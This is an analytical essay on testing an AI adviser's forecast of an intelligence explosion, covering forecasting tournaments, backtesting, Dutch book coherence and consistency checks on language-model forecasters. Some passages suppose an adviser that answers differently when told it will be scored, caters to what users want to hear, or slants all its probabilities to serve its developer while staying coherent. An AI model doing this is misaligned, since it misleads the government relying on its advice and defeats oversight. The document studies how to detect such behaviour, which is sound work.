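Specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score (0.034) than the other forecasters (0.057). They also beat a formula that was given in advance the rate at which countries would go nuclear in each period. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. As the horizon lengthened, errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

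So people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but whether expertise helped depended on the subject. It isn't obvious which of the two an intelligence explosion resembles. Like a nuclear weapons programme, it would need equipment and skilled people that outsiders can partly observe. But proliferation specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb, and an intelligence explosion has no such precedent.

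The data are also thinner than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of them counted as proliferation specialists. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points and rounded very small chances down to zero, so 65% of their answers were zero. The significance test used 126 combinations of candidate country, forecast horizon and year, but only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses and say its main value is to start conversations about follow-up work.

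They also asked how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. One enormous event could therefore have erased a lead based on many smaller ones, and E would be such an event.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

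The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 partly to find out whether short-run accuracy is linked to views about the distant future. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

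Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore reflect the views of people unusually willing to spend months debating existential risks.

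If forecasting skill transfers, the superforecasters' lower estimates deserve extra weight. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the two groups on them. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved. The first three rows are standard tests of language models.

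| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each of the four questions, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. Together, the four results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in AI would raise all four, so the real ratio is probably much smaller.

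Across all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

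The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

This is the most direct human evidence on transfer, and it is discouraging but not decisive. If skill carried over strongly, the more accurate participants would probably lean towards one side of the argument. But a score based on 38 questions is noisy, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. And because nobody knows the right answers for 2100, the comparison can't show whether the more accurate forecasters have better long-run judgement.

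More near-term questions may not help much. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants agreed considerably more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Two people who expect the same AI systems in 2025 will get similar scores, even if only one of them expects disaster by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, the same year as E. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

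### When predicting no change is enough

Individual forecasters in the tournament, both superforecasters and experts, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The median of many participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

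An intelligence explosion would be a sharp break from the trend. An adviser can build a good record by expecting such breaks to be rare, and that record won't show whether it can recognise one that is coming. Suppose two advisers forecast a set of possible breaks, each with a true chance of 5%. An adviser that always says 5% will average a Brier score of 0.0475. One that believes breaks never happen, and so always says zero, will average 0.05, which is only slightly worse. If the events are independent, it takes about 300 questions before that difference is twice its standard error.

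In their 2022 reply to Taleb, Tetlock and colleagues expected the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They wrote that nobody had tested those methods on extreme risks, and that neither they nor their critics knew how rare events must be before the benefit disappears. With a probability of 0.30, E would fall within the range where superforecasters have shown skill. But a critic who thinks the true probability is one in a thousand would class E with the extreme risks, so superforecasters' record can't settle which kind of question E is.

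The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. In a tournament-related survey of the public, people who gave odds of extinction gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with the subject or with probabilities. He added that researchers have studied low-probability forecasting very little.

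### Forecasts that affect the outcome

The government asked for the adviser's forecast of E in order to decide what to do, so the forecast could affect E. If it led to an emergency programme, the programme might slow AI research down, or it might alarm rival countries and speed research up. To forecast E well, the adviser has to predict how people will respond to its own advice. A record of forecasting questions like ForecastBench's on protests in Niger doesn't test that, because those forecasts have no effect on the number of protests.

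Such responses may also have affected the nuclear scores. On average, forecasters overestimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but some of those apparent errors may have been sound warnings about dangers that governments then worked to prevent.

### Answers that nobody will mark

People may forecast differently when their forecasts won't be scored. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues consider this consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views once they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. A more innocent explanation is that these participants think AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable, in which case they would also give low numbers for the near future and high ones for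 later.

Embarrassment may not matter to an AI system, but its training could also make it more reliable on questions that resolve than on those that don't. Developers can use known outcomes to correct its mistakes on resolved questions, but they have no outcomes to check its answers about intelligence explosions against. Those answers may depend more on the arguments common in its training text, or on what the user seems to want to hear.

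A government could test for this by asking the adviser about E many times in separate conversations, saying in some that a panel will score the answer in 2030 and in others that nobody ever will. If the answers differ consistently between the two versions, the adviser behaves differently when told it will be scored. Matching answers would be only mildly reassuring, since the question itself may indicate to the adviser that no useful score is coming.

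### Choosing between ventures on Kickstarter

Strategy usually involves choosing between options, which these tournaments didn't ask anyone to do. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, February 2026) came closer by asking language models and people to predict which of 30 American technology ventures would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The campaigns were still running, so nobody could look up the final results.

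Each model read anonymous summaries of two ventures, about 500 words each, and predicted which venture would raise more money. It judged all 435 possible pairs of the 30 ventures in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the ventures by number of wins and compared that ranking with the amounts raised using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

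The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Three investors with MBA training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the combined choices of 346 managers scored 0.19. The best model put 79% of the pairs in the right order, and the best investor 67%. The paper's introduction gives the investor's figure as 60%.

The model's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), especially since the model was the best of about twenty. The human comparison group included no proven forecasters. In a repeat of the exercise with 26 other ventures and no human participants, the models' correlations were slightly lower. The models' rankings in the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.54, so a model's rank in the first round only moderately predicted its rank in the second.

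Which evaluator did best also depends on the measure of success. Csaszar and colleagues calculated how much each evaluator's top five ventures raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers' picks raised 85% and the best investor's only 50%, even though the investor ranked the ventures much better overall. Someone with money for five ventures would have done better to follow the managers. But the largest venture alone raised about 40% of the actual top five's total, so this measure depends heavily on one or two picks.

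The study resembles strategic advice in that the evaluators weighed a product, a team and risks from written descriptions, and committed to their judgments before real backers decided the outcome. But it differs greatly from E. Its 30 outcomes were known within weeks. Kickstarter has hosted many earlier campaigns, so a model may have learned from its training data what successful ones look like. The task produced a ranking with no probabilities, and an adviser could rank every venture correctly without knowing whether an intelligence explosion has a 30% or a 3% chance. Csaszar and colleagues say researchers still need to test longer horizons, more novel situations and cases where competitors react to a decision, and the government's question involves all three.

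### Testing old models on past surprises

A more direct approach is to backtest older models on past surprises, for example by asking a model whose training data end before the Covid-19 pandemic how likely a pandemic was in 2020. With enough such cases, researchers could see whether the models give sensible probabilities to events that most people did not expect.

Testing a model only on surprises that happened is a mistake, because it rewards the model for giving every surprise a high probability. Suppose the test contains ten of them. A model that gives each one a 90% chance has a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), while a model that gives each one 10% scores 0.81. If the test also includes 90 surprises that people could equally well have feared but that never happened, and the models give the same probabilities as before, the first model's score rises to 0.73 and the second's falls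 to 0.09.

A fair test therefore needs to include surprising events that could have happened but didn't, and these are hard to compile afterwards. Paleka and colleagues examined question sets that researchers had generated from news reports, which mostly cover things that did happen. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself hints at the answer. Some researchers add altered versions of their questions with the opposite answer, but in one such set even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

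Questions written before the outcomes were known avoid this problem. The 2022 tournament would be a good source, because its resolved questions include AI results that exceeded expectations and climate technologies that fell short. A researcher could put these questions to a model whose training ended before the tournament began.

The stated end of a model's training data may be wrong. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cutoff and the first forecasting question.

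The model can also work out an answer from the fact that the researcher testing it already has that answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could already have the answer only if it is no. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only questions for which the researcher could have confirmed any of the possible answers by the time of the test.

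Careful design can reduce all of these problems, but the government still can't test the adviser itself this way. An adviser from late 2026 was trained on text about the pandemic and the AI results that surprised forecasters in 2025. Only an older model can take the test, and it will usually be weaker and trained differently. The government would then need a further argument that the older model's result also holds for the adviser.

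## Coherence: testing an adviser's probabilities against each other

The government can test the adviser it actually has, before anything resolves, by checking whether its answers fit together. A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution contains all of them. The adviser's four numbers fail this test. A is either true or false, so the chance of E is the sum of its chances in those two cases:

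P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

= 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.21

The adviser said 0.30. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a gap of nearly 0.08 remains even with the most favourable rounding in all four figures.

### De Finetti's theorem

Nine percentage points may seem minor in a forecast about 2030. De Finetti's betting account of probability gives a reason to take any such gap seriously. On that account, the adviser should be as willing to sell a one-dollar ticket on E for 30 cents as to buy one. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the adviser's own prices that makes it lose whatever happens. De Finetti's theorem, as Andrews (2026) presents it in *Revealed Rationality*, is that for any finite list of events two conditions are equivalent:

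1. No Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities.
2. Some single probability distribution gives every event on the list its stated probability.

Suppose an adviser gives a 0.20 chance that an explosion starts in 2029, a 0.15 chance that it starts in 2030, and a 0.30 chance that it starts in one of those two years. These probabilities are incoherent because the first two should add up to the third. If the adviser uses them to price tickets that pay $1, a bettor can sell it the two single-year tickets for 35 cents and buy the two-year ticket from it for 30 cents. The bettor keeps 5 cents whatever happens, because if a single-year ticket pays the adviser $1, the two-year ticket pays the bettor $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct such bets against an adviser who violates any basic law of probability.

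The other half of the theorem is that coherent prices never allow a Dutch book. If all the prices come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution. The same is true of any combination of bets, so no combination can lose in every case. Without this half, a Dutch book wouldn't count against an adviser, because coherent advisers might be exposed to one too.

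### The bets against the adviser

Two of the adviser's probabilities are conditional, so bets on them must be void if the condition isn't met. Someone who pays 40 cents for a ticket on E given A gets a dollar if A and E both happen, nothing if A happens without E, and the 40 cents back if A doesn't happen.

The bettor makes four trades with the adviser, where one unit pays a dollar:

- sell one unit on E at 0.30
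- buy one unit on E given A at 0.40
- buy one unit on E given not A at 0.02
- buy 0.38 units on A at 0.50, for a total of 0.19

The table shows the bettor's profit or loss on each trade in all four possible cases.

| Outcome | E | E given A | E given not A | A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and E | −0.70 | +0.60 | 0 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| A without E | +0.30 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.19 | +0.09 |
| E without A | −0.70 | 0 | +0.98 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
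| Neither | +0.30 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.19 | +0.09 |

The first three trades alone would lose 10 cents if A happens and make 28 cents if it doesn't. The bet on A makes 19 cents if A happens and loses 19 cents if it doesn't, so the bettor makes 9 cents either way. That profit equals the gap between 0.30 and 0.21, and the bettor can collect it without knowing anything about AI.

### Repairing the numbers

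The bets prove that the four numbers are inconsistent, but they don't show which one to change, because changing any one of them is enough to make the set consistent.

| Number | Old value | New value | What the adviser would now be claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(E) | 0.30 | 0.21 | An explosion is less likely than it first said |
| P(E given A) | 0.40 | 0.58 | Full automation is more likely to lead to an explosion |
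| P(E given not A) | 0.02 | 0.20 | An explosion could well come without full automation by 2028 |
| P(A) | 0.50 | 0.74 | Full automation by 2028 is more likely |

A government might reasonably want the emergency programme after one of these repairs and not after another. If an official points out the inconsistency, the adviser may well recompute P(E) from the other three numbers, since that is the easiest calculation. That would be sensible if the adviser had worked out the chances of automation carefully and taken 0.30 from the general tone of its training text, but a mistake if the 0.30 rested on good evidence and the 0.40 was a guess. So the official should ask where each number came from before accepting a correction.

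Also, the adviser may need a better definition of E more than it needs new numbers. If it used a looser definition of an explosion for P(E) than for the conditional probabilities, its answers concern two different events and needn't be consistent.

An unsure adviser could give ranges instead of single probabilities. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) restates an older result that ranges are safe from a sure loss if at least one coherent set of single numbers fits inside them. If the adviser had put P(E) between 0.20 and 0.35 and left its other answers alone, it would have passed, because 0.21 lies inside the range. Ranges allow for doubt, but they also reward vagueness, since an adviser that answered "between 0 and 1" to every question could never fail.

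### Objections to Dutch book arguments

The adviser will never place a bet, and a person with incoherent beliefs can always refuse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that losing money can't be the whole problem with incoherence. One reply, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in Frank Ramsey's work, is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The government's decision could depend on how an official questions the adviser in the same way. Suppose the government will launch the programme if the chance of an explosion is above 25%. An official who asks for P(E) gets 0.30 and launches it, while one who asks for the other three numbers and calculates P(E) from them gets 0.21 and doesn't.

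Coherence can also be defended without appealing to bets. According to *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), de Finetti distinguished two senses of coherence, one about bets and one about Brier scores. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a general version of the second, for every continuous scoring rule under which honesty gives the best expected score. They show that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better total score however events turn out, while no set of forecasts outscores a coherent one in every outcome.

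The adviser gives E a probability of 0.30, but its other figures imply a 0.20 chance of A and E together and a 0.01 chance of E without A, which add up to only 0.21. If it replaced 0.20, 0.01 and 0.30 with 0.23, 0.04 and 0.27, its total squared error would fall by 0.0027 in every possible future. This answers the objection about refusing to bet. However, only the total is guaranteed to improve. If an explosion happens, 0.27 is a worse forecast of E than 0.30 was, and the other two numbers improve enough to make up for it. A government that cares only about E therefore has no guarantee that a repair will bring that number closer to the truth.

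Alan Hájek objects that incoherent prices also expose someone to a sure gain, because a generous bettor could reverse the trades that guarantee a loss. He calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to show that people ought to be incoherent. His solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Coherent people can then also collect a sure gain when someone offers one, so incoherence no longer has that advantage, and only incoherent people are exposed to the sure loss.

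Another objection is that a person can reasonably accept either of two bets but refuse to take both. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus home. He might risk two dollars on either bet but not on both, because he could then have to walk. The book against the adviser needs four trades, so it assumes that someone who finds each trade fair will find all four fair together. Defenders answer by measuring payoffs in units of value instead of money, or by imagining an agent who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Neither reply shows that incoherent beliefs are irrational for everyone, whatever they want. But the assumption seems harmless for an adviser that doesn't need the money for something else.

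Coherence is also too strict a standard where logic is hard. Someone who can't tell whether a mathematical claim is a theorem may sensibly give it a probability of one half, but if it is a theorem, coherence requires a probability of 1, and anything less exposes them to a sure loss. Richard Pettigrew's reply is to count only losses that occur in every world that is possible as far as the agent can tell. This would excuse an adviser for being unsure whether a long safety proof was valid, but not for giving the four numbers about E, because the relation between them is elementary.

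A language model may not have beliefs for its probabilities to express. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) say in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that their test measures the coherence of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to what it believes. That is enough for the government's purposes, because the government acts on the responses.

Dragonevskiy's work suggests why a model's answers might conflict even after perfect training. If half the writers in the training text assert a claim, half deny it, and the two camps write in different styles, a model that predicts text perfectly might give the claim 60% when the question sounds like the first camp and 40% when it sounds like the second. A bettor could then buy a $1 bet on the claim from the model at 40 cents and sell it back at 60, gaining 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. In a sense the model has done nothing wrong, because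 style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy grants this but replies that users choose how to word a question, and their wording is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Andrews suggests assigning the model one role, such as a forecaster, and testing its answers within that role, while still counting conflicts between different wordings. A government could ask about E in the style of an AI enthusiasts' forum and then in the style of a central bank report.

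De Finetti's theorem covers only probabilities stated at the same time. Suppose the adviser says that P(E given A) is 0.40, but then puts E at 0.30 once A comes true. A bettor who knew this in advance could sell the adviser the conditional bet at 0.40, buy it back at 0.30 if A happened, and use a side bet on A to guarantee a profit of 5 cents either way. The philosopher David Lewis devised this strategy, but Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the profit is certain only if the adviser has committed to the later number in advance. By 2028 the adviser will have learned much more than A, and changing its mind for a good reason would not make it incoherent.

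### Two measures of incoherence

The profit a bettor could make from an adviser's prices is a natural measure of the adviser's incoherence. But if the adviser never changed its prices, the bettor could repeat the same trades and make unlimited profit. Researchers have capped the profit in two ways.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, an automated trader whose prices move as people trade with it. Someone who moves the price of an event from p to p′ receives log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The measure, V, is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee by moving the prices. For a question and its negation, with stated probabilities p and n, it comes to

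V = −2 log(√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)).

If p and n sum to 1, the two square roots also sum to 1 and V is zero. If the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the bettor moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and makes about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as their pass mark. They allow some inconsistency because a forecaster's answers vary a little from run to run, and an election model that gives a candidate 48% one time and 50% the next can still be useful.

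The adviser's four numbers score about 0.011, so they only just fail. In this market, the bettor does best by lowering the price of E to about 0.25 and adjusting the other three slightly, which is another way to repair the numbers.

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the bettor to one unit of total stakes. The profit that the bettor can guarantee is

max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

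Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and a negative stake is a sale. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Its answer is also the smallest amount d for which moving each probability by at most d can make them coherent, a result Dragonevskiy traces to earlier work.

One direction of that result is easy to show. Let d be the distance from the adviser's prices to the nearest coherent set. If we treat the coherent prices as the true probabilities, each unit staked at the adviser's prices has an expected gain of at most d, so no combination of bets can guarantee more than d per unit. Andrews and Sarkar prove the other direction, that the bettor can always guarantee d per unit.

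Against the adviser, the bettor sells a third of a unit on E at 0.30 and buys a third of a unit each on "A and E" at 0.20 and "E without A" at 0.01. The guaranteed profit is 0.09 ÷ 3 = 0.03. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.27, 0.23 and 0.04, the same three that reduced the adviser's squared error.

The two measures treat small probabilities differently. Suppose one model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums miss 1 by 0.10, so the linear program scores both pairs at 0.05. The logarithmic measure scores the second pair as more than five times as bad as the first. This heavier penalty seems right, because a bet on something priced at 1% pays a hundred times its cost. But the pass mark of 0.01 still allows large inconsistencies about rare disasters. An adviser that put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% under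 one wording of the question and 1% under another would score about 0.005 and pass, though the two answers could justify very different budgets.

### How many relations to test

The linear program tests every logical relation among the events on its list. Andrews points out that if a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent, though asking a new question may still reveal incoherence. The adviser failed only because it gave a fourth number, since any three numbers between 0 and 1 for P(A), P(E given A) and P(E given not A) would have passed.

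Checking all of an adviser's probabilities together soon becomes impractical. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations of outcomes, and nobody knows a method for checking full coherence that stays fast as the list grows. Researchers often check small groups of answers instead, which can miss errors that only appear in a larger group. Suppose an adviser gives each of three companies a 50% chance of being the first to fully automate AI research. Any two of these answers are consistent, but all three add up to 150%, which is impossible because only one company can be first.

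Paleka and colleagues apply ten checks to groups of two to four questions. In the table, C stands for "governments sign a treaty limiting AI research by the end of 2030". The figures come from the adviser's own answers where possible.

| Check | Rule | Version about an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(E) + P(not E) = 1 | If E has 0.30, "no explosion by the end of 2030" must have 0.70 |
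| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one event get the same probability | "By the end of 2030" and "before 1 January 2031" |
| Consequence | If X guarantees Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y) | An explosion by the end of 2028 can't be likelier than one by the end of 2030 |
| And | P(A and E) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(E), and at least P(A) + P(E) − 1 | "A and E" must lie between 0 and 0.30 |
| Or | P(A or E) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(E), and at most their sum | "A or E" must lie between 0.50 and 0.80 |
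| And-or | P(A) + P(E) = P(A or E) + P(A and E) | With 0.20 for "A and E", "A or E" must be 0.60 |
| But | P(A or E) = P(A) + P(E and not A) | With 0.01 for "E and not A", "A or E" must be 0.51 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(E given A) = P(A and E) | 0.50 × 0.40, so "A and E" must be 0.20 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(E given A) × P(C given A and E) = P(A and E and C) | If the treaty has a 0.25 chance given A and E, all three together must have 0.05 |
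| Expected evidence | P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A) | The adviser's figures require 0.21, and it said 0.30 |

The negation check is the simplest, and it can catch a model that tends to say yes to whatever it is asked. The consequence check tests whether the adviser accounts for deadlines. An adviser that gives a probability of 0.25 to an explosion by the end of 2028 and 0.20 to one by the end of 2030 has probably responded to the topic and ignored the date.

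The conditional check compares two estimates that should match. For the first, the adviser estimates the chance of automation and the chance that an explosion follows, then multiplies them. For the second, it judges the whole story at once. A vivid story about automated laboratories making rapid progress might seem more likely than the product of the two separate chances.

The adviser fails the expected evidence check, which says that today's probability should equal the average of what it would become after learning whether A is true. An adviser that expects to lower its estimate on average after learning this should lower it now. The same fault appears elsewhere in the table, where the and-or check requires 0.60 for "A or E" and the but check requires 0.51, so no answer would satisfy both.

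These checks work best if the adviser answers each question in a separate conversation, because an adviser that sees the questions together can use simple arithmetic to make its answers agree. Someone must also confirm that the questions are related in the way the check assumes. Paleka and colleagues use a language model to reject questions that aren't, such as a supposed negation whose detailed criteria don't match the original question's. Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. When *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a model before and after training it to forecast, the model's results improved on most checks but got worse on negation.

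### Coherent advisers that give bad advice

Suppose an adviser is certain that an intelligence explosion will begin in Luxembourg at noon on 1 April 2029. It gives a probability of 1 to everything that follows from this and 0 to everything that contradicts it. It passes every coherence check, because all its bets would win in one possible future, so nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against it. Andrews and Sarkar give a similar example of a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. No choice of questions about events would show either of them to be incoherent.

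Another adviser knows nothing and says 50% to every question. Its answers to a question and its negation sum to 100%, so it passes the negation check. Paleka and colleagues note that it also passes the paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and by their formulas it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the other three, including the conditional check, where its probability for both events together should be 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 but it says 0.50. Even with no knowledge of AI, it could pass all ten checks on questions about an intelligence explosion by treating each basic event as an independent coin toss and multiplying correctly.

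Training a model for coherence can push it towards either of these extremes. Dragonevskiy trained language models against a simulated bettor, in a preprint that deserves some caution because it is one person's work on fairly small models. Half of the first runs ended in uninformative answers, and preventing this required an extra penalty for poor calibration. A larger model showed almost no measured incoherence but was nearly certain about most questions.

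The most worrying case for a government is an adviser that slants all its answers in one direction. Start with the first repair, in which P(E) is 0.21 and the other three numbers stay as they were. Now suppose the adviser exaggerates, perhaps because its developer would benefit from an emergency programme. It gives every future that contains an explosion four times its proper weight relative to the others and rescales the total to 1. Its answers become:

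- P(A) = 0.67
- P(E given A) = 0.73
- P(E given not A) = 0.08
- P(E) = 0.52

Apart from rounding, these numbers are coherent, because they all come from one distribution. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could have its adviser divide the weights by four instead, which would lower P(E) to 0.06. That adviser would also pass the test. Asking more questions about explosions wouldn't reveal the slant if the adviser applied it every time. More generally, Andrews notes that the beliefs behind a coherent set of answers "could be arbitrary".

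A coherence test can therefore rank two advisers in the wrong order. If the evidence supported a probability of 0.21, the original adviser's 0.30 would be much closer than the slanted adviser's 0.52, but only the original adviser fails the test.

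## Whether coherent models are more accurate

An adviser that slants every answer can do better on a coherence test than a more accurate one. Coherence and accuracy might still be correlated across models, because a model that handles evidence well should do better on both. If so, a government could use a coherence test to learn something about its adviser's accuracy years before 2030. Researchers can test for this correlation on questions that resolve, by checking whether models with more consistent answers also have better Brier scores.

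Even if coherent models tend to be more accurate, the link would also have to hold when a single model becomes more or less coherent, because the government has one adviser. It would have to survive training on the coherence tests, which the adviser's developer may have done, and extend to events without precedent, since the government wants to ask about one.

### Ten checks compared with the Brier score

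Paleka and colleagues made the first broad comparison. They used eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. They had several models answer both directly and after writing out their reasoning, and counted each version as a separate forecaster.

The researchers took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write another 1,000 from news reports. All resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. For each of the ten checks, they built 200 groups of related questions from the market set and 300 from the news set, and asked every question separately. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, because including them would have exaggerated the link between coherence and accuracy.

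They measured inconsistency partly by the profit a bettor could guarantee. Their other measure imagines a forecaster that runs a simulated world 400 times and counts how often each event happens. Such a forecaster's answers would disagree slightly by chance, so the measure compares a model's inconsistency with that sampling error. For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities p and n, it is

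|p + n − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + n(1 − n) + 0.001),

and a score above 0.129 fails. The adviser's four numbers score 0.16 on the version for expected evidence, so they fail on this measure too.

The table shows the correlation between each check's score and the Brier score. Lower is better for both scores, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Market questions, profit | News questions, profit | Market questions, sampling error | News questions, sampling error |
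|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
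| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

These correlations come from only 14 forecasters on the market questions and 12 on the news questions. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.77 to 0.27, so the negation result on news questions may be chance. With 40 results for individual checks, some of the high figures are probably chance too. But the two conditional checks did well in all four columns, which is harder to explain by chance. They may be more informative because the model has to judge how one event affects the likelihood of another, while it can pass the negation check with a subtraction.

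The adviser's failure on the expected evidence check is weak evidence about its accuracy, because the check's correlations with accuracy range from −0.11 to 0.77. The failure was also small by 2024 standards. A bettor would make a profit of about 0.011 from the adviser's four numbers, compared with an average of 0.04 to 0.05 from the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave on the same check. o1-mini also failed more than half of the negation checks. The government would probably learn more by asking the adviser, in a new conversation, for the chance that A and E both happen. The adviser's other answers imply that this chance is 0.20.

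### How much general ability explains

Some models are better than others at most things, which would make them both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues examined this using MMLU, an exam in many subjects that has nothing to do with forecasting. Their forecasters' error rates on its college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with Brier scores on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The profit measure, which combines ten consistency checks designed for forecasters, had only slightly higher correlations of 0.62 and 0.49, and with so few forecasters those differences could easily be chance.

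The ability MMLU measures can't fully explain the link between consistency and accuracy. If it did, consistency couldn't correlate with accuracy more strongly than MMLU scores do, but the conditional check's correlation is 0.92, well above MMLU's 0.55. MMLU is a crude measure of ability, though, and the researchers could only match its scores to their forecasters approximately, so a better measure might explain more of the link.

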